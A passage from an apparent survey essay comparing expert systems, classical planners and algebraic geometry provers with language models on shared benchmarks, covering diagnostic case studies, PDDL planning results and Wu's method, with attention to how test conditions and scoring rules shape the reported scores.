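The doctors scored 20% under conditions that differed from normal practice. All 21 were generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience, but the cases came from every specialty. They spent about 12 minutes on each case and weren't allowed to use search engines, language models or other online medical resources, partly because they could have found the published answers there. In practice, a generalist with a patient like this would look things up and send the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge both points and ask whether MAI-DxO should be compared with an individual doctor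 or a whole hospital team. The test also contains no healthy patients, so it can't show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who has none.

The language models' training data may have included some of the cases, although the journal keeps them behind a paywall. To check this, the researchers held back the 56 newest cases until the system was finished. Most of these appeared after the models' training data had been collected. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older cases, so memorised answers probably don't explain much of its score.

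*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tests language models on 61 of the journal's cases, collects 20 answers per case from each model, and compares results on cases published before and after each model's training data ends. It counts an answer as correct if the right diagnosis appears anywhere in the list, which is much easier than naming a single disease. It also gives the models comments from clinicians, some expert and some deliberately misleading, and these can make the models' advice better or worse. A language model's score can therefore also depend on what people contribute.

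*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest collection, with 47,648 questions from 7,102 of the conferences. The researchers also built Dr. CaBot, which searches the medical literature and writes a full discussion of a case, as the human discussants do. Five physicians read discussions of 31 cases without knowing whether a human or CaBot had written them, and correctly identified the source only 26% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so the physicians noticed some difference but mostly mistook the machine's discussions for the human's. They also rated CaBot's discussions higher. CaBot's training data could include the conferences, but the researchers found similar performance on recent ones.

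One of their experiments shows how much a score depends on the information the program is given. They divided 377 cases into stages, with more information at each, and asked for a list of possible diagnoses after every stage. o3's list contained the right answer in 27% of cases after the first stage, and its accuracy on the same cases had risen by 28 percentage points by the fifth.

In 2026, Buckley and colleagues added a harder test using referral letters for 72 patients whose own doctors had failed to find a diagnosis. CaBot, now running on GPT-5.4, got 69% right according to the summary of the results, but this counts any answer in the right broad category. It named the specific disease or gene in 64% of cases and put it first in 49%. For 46 of the 72 patients, the answer counted as correct was only the leading hypothesis of the specialists who had reviewed the case. In the 26 cases whose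 letters didn't mention the diagnosis, CaBot named the disease or gene in eight and put it first in six (23%). That last figure seems the most relevant to a doctor with an unsolved case.

Other recent results are less favorable. The hospital group Mass General Brigham reports testing 21 language models on 29 published cases, revealing the information in stages. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the researchers ran the test during 2025, medical students scored every stage against a standard medical manual, and the models often made mistakes. A model that starts with a poor list of candidate diseases but ends with the right one would do badly on some stages of this test and get full marks on Nori and colleagues' test.

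### DXplain against ChatGPT and Gemini

All these comparisons are between a program and doctors of the same period. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, gave the same cases to an expert system and to language models. The expert system was DXplain, which their own laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s. It has profiles of more than 2,680 diseases and covers more than 6,100 findings. The language models were ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, both tested in March 2024.

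The 36 cases came from real patients at three academic medical centres. The laboratory had kept the cases for over 20 years, and as far as the researchers could find, nobody had ever published them. The researchers had also never used them to build DXplain, so neither DXplain nor the language models should have seen the answers.

The researchers gave ChatGPT and Gemini the text of each case and told them to list at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood. Halfway through, Gemini returned a message that it was only a language model, and the researchers had to reword the instruction. DXplain can't process free text, so six physicians who had no part in developing it marked up the cases by hand, three to a case. They marked every clinical finding and, separately, the ones they thought relevant to the diagnosis. Two of the researchers, who didn't know the diagnoses, then translated any finding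 that at least two physicians had marked into DXplain's vocabulary.

The researchers entered each case with and without laboratory results, and counted how often the correct diagnosis appeared among the first 25.

| Correct diagnosis, out of 36 cases | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 | DXplain, all findings | DXplain, relevant findings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the first 25, no laboratory results | 15 | 14 | 20 | 18 |
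| In the first 5, no laboratory results | 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| In the first 25, with laboratory results | 23 | 21 | 26 | 23 |
| In the first 5, with laboratory results | 13 | 8 | 14 | 14 |

With all findings, DXplain was ahead or level in every row, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The differences came closest to significance without laboratory results, where DXplain's 20 cases against the language models' 15 and 14 gave P values of .09 and .08. With laboratory results, the P values were .36 and .19. Mass General Brigham said in a press release that DXplain "performed somewhat better", which is accurate for these 36 cases, but the study can't show that it would do better on new ones. Gemini put the right disease in its first five less often with laboratory results than without them, probably by chance, which suggests that the smaller numbers are noisy.

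The systems missed different cases. Across all versions of the input, DXplain failed to list the correct diagnosis in nine cases, but at least one of the language models listed it in six of those. DXplain listed it in seven of the 12 cases that ChatGPT missed. This count favours DXplain slightly, because it was run four times on each case and the language models were run twice.

Feldman and colleagues also examined why DXplain failed. When the findings were vague, such as fever and chills, it ranked common diseases above rare ones. Its profile of cryoglobulinemia, a disorder of blood proteins, lacked one relevant laboratory finding. In a case of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the main artery, the patient had had chest pain for three weeks, and DXplain counted that duration too heavily against the disease. A developer could correct the last two errors in minutes once someone had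 discovered them.

### What newer models would change

ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were already old when the study came out, and Feldman and colleagues expected the results to change. The best available evidence of how much is the interactive test, where GPT-4o scored 49.3% and o3 scored 78.6% with the same simple instructions. If a newer model gained even half of those 29 points on the 36 unpublished cases, it would list the right diagnosis in about 28 of them, compared with DXplain's 26. A gain on one test may not carry over to another, but DXplain led the early 2024 models by only three cases and is very unlikely to still lead newer ones.

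Results depend on more than the model's age. Feldman and colleagues mention that Rutledge gave the same 36 cases to GPT-4 and found the correct diagnosis among its first six answers 61% of the time. They say this fits well with their own 64%, but their figure counts the first 25 answers. Among the first five, ChatGPT had the diagnosis in only 13 cases, or 36%. One extra place on the list is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points, which is three times DXplain's lead. Asking for 25 diagnoses instead of a few may have changed the order, or the researchers may have used different versions of the model or different standards for a match.

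Newer language models could also take over the hand-coding. Feldman and colleagues report early work in which a language model extracts the findings from a case and translates them for DXplain. If that works well, the expert system would no longer need six physicians to code the findings. Its score would then depend partly on the language model, so a good result would be hard to credit to either paradigm.

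### Why 58% and 85.5% are not two points on a line

The tests behind INTERNIST-1's 58% in 1982 and MAI-DxO's 85.5% in 2025 both used cases from the same journal but differed in almost every other way. The gain between the two scores, about 0.6 percentage points a year, is therefore not a reliable long-term trend for AI diagnosis.

| | INTERNIST-1, 1982 | DXplain, 2025 | MAI-DxO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
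| Who finds the relevant facts | A person codes the whole case | Physicians mark findings, researchers code them | The program asks for them |
| Choice of cases | Only diseases in the knowledge base | Difficult cases; all diseases turned out to be in the knowledge base | 304 consecutive cases |
| What counts as correct | Definite, or first on the list | Anywhere in the first 25 | One final answer, graded 4 or 5 |
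| What the percentage counts | Diagnoses, several per patient | Patients | Patients |

Changing only the scoring rule can reverse the trend. DXplain scores 72%, 14 points above INTERNIST-1. If the correct diagnosis must be among its first five, DXplain drops to 39%, and expert systems seem to have got worse over four decades.

The human scores show the same problem more clearly. On the 1969 cases, the discussants found 81% of diagnoses and the hospital's clinicians 65%. On the recent ones, the generalists found 20%. This drop reflects different conditions rather than a decline in doctors' skill. The 1969 clinicians were treating the patient, and the discussants were experts who had the findings laid out for them. The generalists of 2025 had a few minutes, a chat window and no reference works. Since a change in conditions can shift doctors' scores by about 60 points, a 27-point difference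 between two programs can't be attributed to better AI.

It is hard to say how much the human coding contributed to the early results. In the sample case that Miller and colleagues print, the user typed 50 findings that were present and 15 that were absent. To produce that list, someone had to understand several pages of medical prose and pick out the findings. MYCIN needed similar help, though it asked for the facts one at a time. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows a person typing the answers. A language model does this reading itself, which would have been the hardest part of the job for an early program.

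But coding also lost information. INTERNIST-1 had no way to represent time, so the user entered all the findings as one list, regardless of the order in which they had appeared. It couldn't always distinguish a slightly low potassium level from a dangerously low one. And the people who coded cases didn't always pick the right facts. When Feldman and colleagues had three physicians mark the relevant findings, all three marked only 20% of the findings, and just one physician marked half of them. With laboratory results included, DXplain did better on all the findings than on the physicians' selection, by 26 cases to 23.

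Language models still need doctors to do some of the work. The cases they read are polished accounts in which doctors have already examined the patient and described the scans. Buckley and colleagues found that CaBot correctly answered only 58 to 67% of questions about radiology images, so it would probably diagnose less accurately if it had to interpret the scans itself.

A fair comparison between the two periods would give old and new systems the same material. Researchers could test a current model on the 19 cases from 1969, but its training data may contain the answers, along with half a century of later medicine. A cleaner test would run DXplain on new cases, using a language model to code the cases for it. The closest comparison so far used 36 unpublished cases to compare DXplain with two language models from a single month in 2024, but it didn't include INTERNIST-1.

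### Why expert systems stopped gaining ground

INTERNIST-1's knowledge base took 15 person-years of work, or about one person-year for every 33 diseases. At that pace, DXplain's 2,680 profiles would take about 80 person-years. The work never ends because medicine changes and old entries turn out to be wrong. Yu and colleagues credit part of MYCIN's success to constant updates. In one of their ten cases, the best treatment had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals.

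INTERNIST-1's most common error in the 1982 test, made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong disease. In one case it treated low potassium as a result of brain dysfunction caused by liver failure, when low potassium helps cause that condition. The disease profiles didn't separate causes from effects, so adding more profiles of the same kind wouldn't have fixed the problem. Miller and colleagues planned to restructure the whole knowledge base for the program's successor.

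Nori and colleagues give the same reason for the limited spread of early probabilistic systems, which also needed experts to supply detailed figures on how findings relate to diseases. Language models got their medical knowledge as a by-product of training on huge amounts of text. DXplain could still match them in 2024, so the expert-system approach hadn't stalled at a low level of performance in diagnosis. But each improvement to DXplain takes specialists' time and helps only with medicine, while a new general model can be better at diagnosis without anyone having worked on it. Because the two kinds of system improve for different reasons, DXplain's slow growth can't be used to predict how fast language models will improve.

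### The expert-system boom as a guide to this one

*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) examines whether the history of expert systems still holds lessons for the present boom. In 1985, investment in expert systems was about $1 billion a year. Some companies sold "shells", which were inference engines without rules, and others sold special workstations to run them. The shells were a poor business because the rules were the expensive part, and cheaper general-purpose computers overtook the workstations. Customers found that the systems were unreliable at the edges of their knowledge, couldn't learn and cost a lot to maintain. By the late 1980s, funding for AI research had dropped sharply.

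Senator sees the same excitement today, on a far larger scale. Corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024. At the main American AI conference, eight papers had "expert" or "expert system" in their titles in 1980, and 264 had "large language model" or "LLM" in 2025. He also notes that the hardware for language models comes from some of the world's richest companies, while manufacturers built expert-system workstations in small numbers, mainly for research labs.

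He describes three ways a boom can end. The first is disillusionment, where expectations collapse and funding disappears, as happened with expert systems. The second is realism, where people slowly learn what the technology is good for and build it into larger systems. The third is explosion, where the technology meets or exceeds expectations, as the internet eventually did. He considers a version of realism most likely, and admits that he also hopes for it.

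This is a weak forecast because the three endings cover nearly everything that could happen, and the expert-system boom is an example of only one. Senator doesn't claim more than that, and deliberately leaves out the technical debate about what language models can do. Such analogies are more useful for identifying causes than for predicting outcomes. If the cost of hand-gathered knowledge ended the first boom, one can check whether language models also depend on such knowledge.

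MAI-DxO is a small test of hand-built medical method, because it adds a panel of five doctors to a general model. The panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several developers. For o3, one of the strongest, the standard panel added only about three points, which wasn't statistically significant, although it made the diagnoses much cheaper. In this case, the hand-built part mattered less as the model improved, the opposite of the pattern that held expert systems back.

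Another cause that Senator lists does apply to language models. Diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so even the expert systems of the 1980s that did it well changed little about how much doctors could get done. A language model that solved every case conference in the journal would face the same limit.

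## Automated planning: classical planners and language models on the same tasks

DXplain and two language models diagnosed the same 36 patient cases, too few to show which was better. Automated planning allows a much stricter comparison between paradigms because its tasks are exactly defined and a program can check every answer. In one recent test, the best language model and the best planner each solved about two thirds of 360 new tasks. This result is good evidence of how they compare on those tasks but much weaker evidence of a common trend, since planners took 13 years to solve 30 more tasks, while language models solved 245 more in about three years.

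### A delivery as a planning task

A planning task consists of a start state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. For example, a truck and a package might both start in Paris, and the goal might be to have the package in London.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
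| Load the package in Paris | Truck in Paris, package in Paris | Package on the truck, no longer in Paris |
| Drive from Paris to London | Truck in Paris | Truck in London, no longer in Paris |
| Unload the package in London | Truck in London, package on the truck | Package in London, no longer on the truck |

The plan is to load, drive and unload. This task is trivial, but the number of possible states grows very quickly. With one truck, ten cities and ten packages, the truck can be in any of the ten cities, and each package can be in any city or in the truck, so there are 10 × 11^10, or about 260 billion, possible states.

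Researchers write such tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file lists the kinds of object, the possible facts and the actions. A task file gives the objects, the start state and the goal. Any number of tasks can use the same domain file.

### How a planner and a language model look for a plan

Most modern planners use heuristic search. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, by Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), describes the common version, greedy best-first search. The planner keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet explored. It takes the one that seems closest to the goal, works out every state that one more action could produce, and adds the new ones to the list. It repeats this until it reaches the goal.

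LAMA, a widely used planner from 2010, estimates which state is closest to the goal partly by using the FF heuristic. This heuristic solves an easier version of the task in which actions never make a fact false, so a truck that drives from Paris to London is then in both cities. In the example, LAMA can start by loading the package or by driving off without it. After loading, the easier version needs two more steps. After driving off empty, it needs three (drive back, load and unload), while the real task needs four because the truck also has to return to London. LAMA therefore explores loading first.

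LAMA also uses landmarks, which are facts that every possible plan must make true at some point. Here, the package must at some point be on the truck. LAMA derives both estimates directly from the PDDL files, so nobody has to write rules about trucks, whereas the programmers of a classical chess engine had to supply values for the pieces. Goebel and Zips (2025) explain in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* that LAMA uses any time left after finding its first plan to search for better ones.

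A language model gets the same two files as text and must write out the list of actions. It has no search routine to keep track of the states, so unlike a planner, it can write an impossible action. A program called VAL checks the finished plan action by action, and a single mistake makes the plan invalid. A plan of several hundred steps therefore requires even more reliability at each step than a forty-move chess game.

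### 360 new tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested classical planners and language models on the same tasks in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so no model could have seen the answers in training. One domain is Blocksworld, in which the planner restacks blocks. Its tasks can involve up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

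The planners were LAMA and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The language models had one attempt per task and no tools, and their prompt contained worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. In a second round, the researchers replaced all the names in the files with random strings. The current version of the study includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in 2026.

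| System | Solved, out of 360 | Solved with names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is too small to settle which is better. If tasks are treated as independent draws within each domain, the standard error of the difference is also about 11 tasks. Each model attempted each task only once, which adds to the uncertainty. In one domain, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31 tasks with the normal names and 41 with random strings, even though the strings should have made the tasks harder. The increase from 20 tasks for GPT-4.1 to 205 for GPT-5, however, is far too large to be chance.

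### Opposite strengths in Spanner and Rovers

The two leading totals are close, but they come from very different results in the individual domains.

| Domain, 45 tasks each | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 28 | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 18 | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: paint a floor with robots | 10 | 21 | 25 | 18 |
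| Miconic: run an elevator | 45 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: collect samples on a planet | 34 | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes through a maze | 21 | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect tools, tighten nuts | 15 | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 33 | 30 | 34 |

In Spanner, an agent walks down a one-way corridor, picks up spanners and tightens nuts at the end. Each spanner works only once, so an agent that leaves too many behind can never finish. The agent can solve the task simply by picking up every spanner on the way. But the FF heuristic ignores anything an action makes false, including that a spanner stops being usable after one nut, so its estimates assume one spanner is enough for all the nuts. This probably explains why LAMA does so badly in Spanner, even though the longest plan it found there has only 21 steps.

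Rovers has no such simple recipe. Several vehicles have to divide the work of collecting samples, taking pictures and sending data, and the plans can run to more than 1,000 steps. Even LAMA solved over twice as many of these tasks as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The elevator tasks in Miconic are simple but can also require very long plans. The planners solved all 45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36.

The overall ranking therefore depends on which domains the test includes. Scorpion Maidu would lead by 204 to 200 without Spanner, and by 211 to 201 without Childsnack. Picking the better of the two systems for each domain in hindsight would solve 279 tasks, more than either solves alone. The two are therefore complementary, and neither total is a good measure of general planning ability.

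Even within language models, planning may not be one ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 questions about planning tasks to open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They compared statistical models with one to four underlying abilities and preferred one with two, in which the chance of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ1 - b1) × σ(θ2 - b2)

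Here θ1 and θ2 are the language model's two abilities, b1 and b2 are the question's difficulty for each, and σ converts a difference into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, p is 0.27, and perfecting the stronger ability only raises p to 0.30.

Larger models and longer reasoning helped with questions about single steps, such as whether an action is possible and what it changes. They made little difference on questions about the whole task, such as whether a state is reachable and which landmarks every plan must pass through. LAMA computes landmarks explicitly, so this result fits the idea that planners and language models have different strengths. The result may not hold for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5, which are probably much larger than the models in the study.

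### Random strings instead of names

A classical planner treats "truck" and "xq7" the same way, so renaming the objects and actions in a task doesn't affect its score. A language model may use names such as "drive" and "load" to recall similar tasks from its training data. These names also carry legitimate information about what an action is for, so a lower score without them doesn't prove that the model had memorised anything.

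The effect of renaming varied widely. GPT-5 lost 26% of the tasks it had solved, DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%. Newer models didn't always lose less, since Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 12% and is older than GPT-5. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score barely changed, but it used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

Random strings don't rule out memory completely, because a model can recognize a domain from its structure. Google's models show their reasoning, and Corrêa and colleagues found there that Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. It never identified the other four domains. It lost seven tasks in each group, out of 104 in the recognized domains and 141 in the others. If recognition had kept its score up, it should have lost far more in the domains it didn't identify. This is fairly strong evidence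 that Gemini 3.1 Pro can plan without recognizing the domain, though its general training in planning may still help.

### Why earlier tests found that language models couldn't plan

Only a few years earlier, researchers had concluded that language models could not plan. Much of the evidence came from *PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests that turns PDDL tasks into prompts. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam et al., 2023) used these tasks and reported that about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked, averaged across domains. GPT-4 solved about a third of 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, but only one of the 600 when the researchers disguised the names and gave no example.

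In September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati repeated the test with o1-preview, an early reasoning model (*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*). It solved 97.8% of the same 600 tasks, but only 37.3% when the names were random strings. Even with the normal names, it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger tasks with 6 to 20 blocks. The researchers also made 100 tasks impossible to solve, and o1-preview recognized only 27 of them as impossible.

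Most of the later improvement must come from the models. When Corrêa and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the same prompt, the models solved 0, 20 and 205 tasks respectively. Easier tasks can't explain the improvement, because those in the 360-task test are much harder. An easier format is also unlikely to explain it, because the researchers used PDDL. Without an example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved only 106 Blocksworld tasks in PDDL, compared with 210 in plain English. The researchers think the likely cause is OpenAI's training of GPT-5 on problems that require reasoning.

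In 2025, Goebel and Zips still found classical planners far ahead of language models on 93 public tasks from competitions held between 2000 and 2014. The planner Fast Downward, run with LAMA's settings and a ten-minute limit, solved 91. The best language models, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, each solved 59. They did very well at stacking blocks and running elevators but badly at tidying a house, where each solved one of 19 tasks.

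The results of this study and the 360-task test differ at least partly because this study used older language models. Its newest ones date from February 2025, before GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two studies agree on models from that period, since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of similar age, was also well behind LAMA on the 360 tasks, solving 157 to LAMA's 204.

The choice of tasks also matters. Fast Downward solved all but two of the 93 tasks, so a language model could have beaten it by at most two. LAMA failed at 156 of the 360 harder tasks, which left plenty of room for another system to do better. Goebel and Zips also asked the models to justify every action in a fixed format, which makes answers longer, and two Gemini models sometimes ran out of space before they produced a plan. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 93 tasks with both prompts would show how much the format matters.

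Tests of later models are not fully comparable with either study. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of PlanBench tasks. Without a planner, Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the tasks on average, while GPT-5.4 solved between 7% and 49%, depending on the set. GPT-5.4 did worse on average than the smaller GPT-5-mini, which solved 77%. When GPT-5.4 translated the tasks into PDDL for a classical planner to solve, the success rate was between 90% and 100%.

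These figures are less reliable than VAL's because the researchers had GPT-5-mini compare each answer with a reference plan. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the success rates on these four sets varied by 6 to 10 points. That variation is much too small to explain a gap between 7% and 97%, but differences in how much the models reasoned before answering could. The results support the finding that some language models can now plan, but they don't show that every newer model plans better.

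### Two slopes on one axis

Of the 360 tasks, the classical planner LAMA (2010) solved 204 and Scorpion Maidu (2023) solved 234, a gain of about 2.3 tasks a year. Among language models, GPT-3.5 solved none and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. That is a gain of about 75 tasks a year counting from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, or about 120 counting from January 2024, the date of the GPT-3.5 version tested.

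The slopes do differ, but they measure different kinds of progress. LAMA and Scorpion Maidu ran under the same limits, so the 30-task gain comes from better software alone. In practice, planner users also benefited from faster computers, as chess players did. The slope for language models reflects everything that changed between GPT-3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, including the computing power used to train them and to produce each answer.

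A chart of the best score from any kind of system would show 204 in 2010, 234 in 2023 and 245 in 2026, which looks like slow progress that sped up a little at the end. It would leave out the language models' faster rise from 0 to 233, because those scores were below the planners' record. A forecaster who extended the planners' line in 2023 would have predicted about 241 for 2026, which is close to 245 only because Gemini 3.1 Pro happened to be near the planners' level when the researchers tested it.

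The language models' rate of improvement isn't a safe basis for a forecast either. At 75 tasks a year, they would reach the maximum of 360 in about a year and a half. Most of the rise also came in one step, the 185-task difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which came out less than four months apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 12 more tasks than Gemini 3 Pro. A series that starts at zero has no doubling time, and a test with a fixed number of tasks can't show steady exponential growth for long.

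The scores are therefore comparable, but they do not form a single trend, because the planners improved through better heuristics and search methods, while the language models improved through training.

### Equal memory, money or time

Corrêa and colleagues gave every system the same tasks but very different amounts of computing power. The planners ran on one processor core and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, over 120 times the planners' memory limit. It couldn't start on the planners' hardware, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost certainly couldn't either. The researchers estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners, even when they solve no more tasks.

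It is harder to say how planners would perform with a language model's budget. In the 2024 test, Valmeekam and colleagues paid $42.12 per 100 tasks for o1-preview, or about 42 cents each. If a processor core costs five cents an hour (an assumed price), 42 cents would pay for more than eight hours, about 17 times the planners' 30-minute limit. But the extra time might not help much. In the delivery example, each additional package multiplies the number of states by 11, so a planner that had to search them all could handle only about one more package. The planner could also run out of memory first, because it has to store the states it has seen.

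Language models would also benefit from a bigger computing budget. VAL checks whether a plan is valid, so a user could request ten plans and keep any that passed, which would solve at least as many tasks as a single attempt. The ranking at equal budgets therefore depends on how much each side gains from extra computing, which the 360-task test didn't measure.

A short time limit would favour planners. On the small Blocksworld tasks, o1-preview took 40 seconds on average and Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second. But these comparisons leave out the time a person spends writing the PDDL files that a planner needs. A language model can also accept a description in plain English, so it could be faster overall for a task that someone needs to solve only once.

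The 360-task test accepts any valid plan, however long. Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners would have a decisive advantage if it required the shortest plan. Some search methods can prove that no shorter plan exists, but the researchers know of no purely generative method that can. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often puts every block on the table and then rebuilds the stacks, which is safe but often takes more moves than necessary. LAMA doesn't guarantee the shortest plan either, so a shortest-plan test would need different classical planners, which would probably solve far fewer of these very large tasks.

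### Language models that write for a planner

A language model can also write the heuristic that guides a planner's search. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked language models to write heuristics as Python programs. For each domain, they requested 25 programs, tested them on small training tasks and kept the best one. The planner then used this heuristic on much larger tasks. Since the search allows only legal actions, a bad heuristic can slow the planner down but can't produce an invalid plan.

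The test had 720 tasks from the same eight domains. A simple planner written in Python solved 373 of them using heuristics written by DeepSeek-R1. The best of six standard heuristics solved 324 in Fast Downward, which is written in C++ and runs much faster. A machine-learning method that learned a heuristic for each domain solved 371. All the language-model heuristics in the study cost about $7 in total, because the researchers paid only once per domain.

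In Spanner, DeepSeek-R1's heuristic assigns a separate spanner to each nut and adds a large penalty if there aren't enough spanners. The FF heuristic doesn't account for this. DeepSeek-R1's heuristic solved 70 of the 90 tasks, while each of the standard heuristics solved 30. DeepSeek-R1 also solved a larger share of tasks by writing heuristics (52%) than by writing plans itself in the 360-task test (44%), though the two sets contain different tasks.

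The researchers compared single heuristics in a basic search, so these results don't show that the new heuristics beat the best complete planners. LAMA, for example, combines several heuristics with other improvements. When Chen and colleagues ran it on the same competition tasks, though on different hardware, it solved 400 tasks in those eight domains.

Chen and colleagues also had language models write policies, which are programs that choose each action without searching. Their software replaces any illegal choice with a random legal action, so every plan that reaches the goal is valid. On 900 tasks in ten domains, the policies solved 563 and LAMA solved 557. The policies solved all 90 tasks in each of six domains, but none in Floortile or Sokoban. Some of the policies' delivery plans were up to 100 times worse than LAMA's because the policy kept undoing its own steps. The researchers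 then used small training tasks to choose between a policy alone and a policy combined with search for each domain, and this system solved 630 tasks.

Replacing the names made the language models' policies worse in two domains. It made their heuristics better in three domains and worse in two. The researchers can't explain the improvements. But once the model has written the program, the search no longer depends on what the names mean.

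Models that are good at writing plans aren't always good at writing heuristics. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) tested newer models on hierarchical planning, which uses given recipes to break large tasks into smaller ones. With heuristics by Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, the planner solved 148 of 180 tasks. It solved 112 with heuristics by the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 100 with those by Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 had matched LAMA when writing plans itself, but in five of the six domains it produced no heuristics that would run.

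## Geometry proofs: an old algebraic method beside neural systems

In the planning test, the same researchers ran up-to-date versions of both kinds of system. Often only the new system gets this care, and the old one's score comes from a single run that nobody tries to improve. This happened in geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system, solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, and that Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s, solved 10. Three months later, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues reran Wu's method on a laptop and solved 15, as they reported in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024).

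### How Wu's method proves a theorem

The Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün introduced the method in the late 1970s. It turns a geometry statement into polynomial equations in the coordinates of the points, then uses the equations for the given facts to remove variables from the equation for the conclusion, one at a time. If nothing is left at the end, the theorem is true.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Proving olympiad geometry theorems on a superconducting quantum processor*, use a small example, the theorem that the diagonals of a square are perpendicular. (Their hardware is exotic, but the algebra is the usual one.) Put the corners at A = (0, 0), B = (a, 0), C = (c, d) and D = (e, f). The diagonals AC and BD are perpendicular if

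ce + df - ac = 0

Each fact about the square then simplifies the left side.

| Fact | Equation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| AB is perpendicular to AD | e = 0 | df - ac |
| AB is parallel to CD | f = d | d² - ac |
| AD is parallel to BC | c = a | d² - a² |
| AB and BC are equally long | d² = a² | 0 |

The first row leaves out the assumption that A and B are different points, which means a isn't zero. Perpendicular sides give ae = 0, and e = 0 follows only under that assumption. Wu's method produces such conditions automatically.

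In harder theorems, the facts rarely allow such simple substitutions. Suppose the conclusion contains px + s, and a given fact is qx + r = 0, where p, q, r and s are themselves polynomials. To remove x, the program computes

q(px + s) - p(qx + r) = qs - pr

If each of the four polynomials has ten terms, the result can have 200. Repeating this step can make the polynomials grow exponentially, according to *Quantum automated theorem proving* (2026). On the laptop, Wu's method either solved a problem almost immediately or ran out of memory within five minutes. It follows a fixed procedure and doesn't search among alternatives, so extra processors don't help much.

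### Deduction rules and extra points

Rule-based provers work more like people. A deductive database applies its rules to the facts in the problem, then to the results, until nothing new follows. Trinh and colleagues added a component that collects equalities between angles, ratios and distances and solves them together. For example, it derives b = d from a - b = b - c and d - c = a - d.

These rules can only combine points that are already in the figure, and many proofs need a new point. For example, to show that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, one can add the midpoint D of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD then have the same three side lengths, so the angles at B and C are equal. Choosing the point is hard because there are infinitely many candidates.

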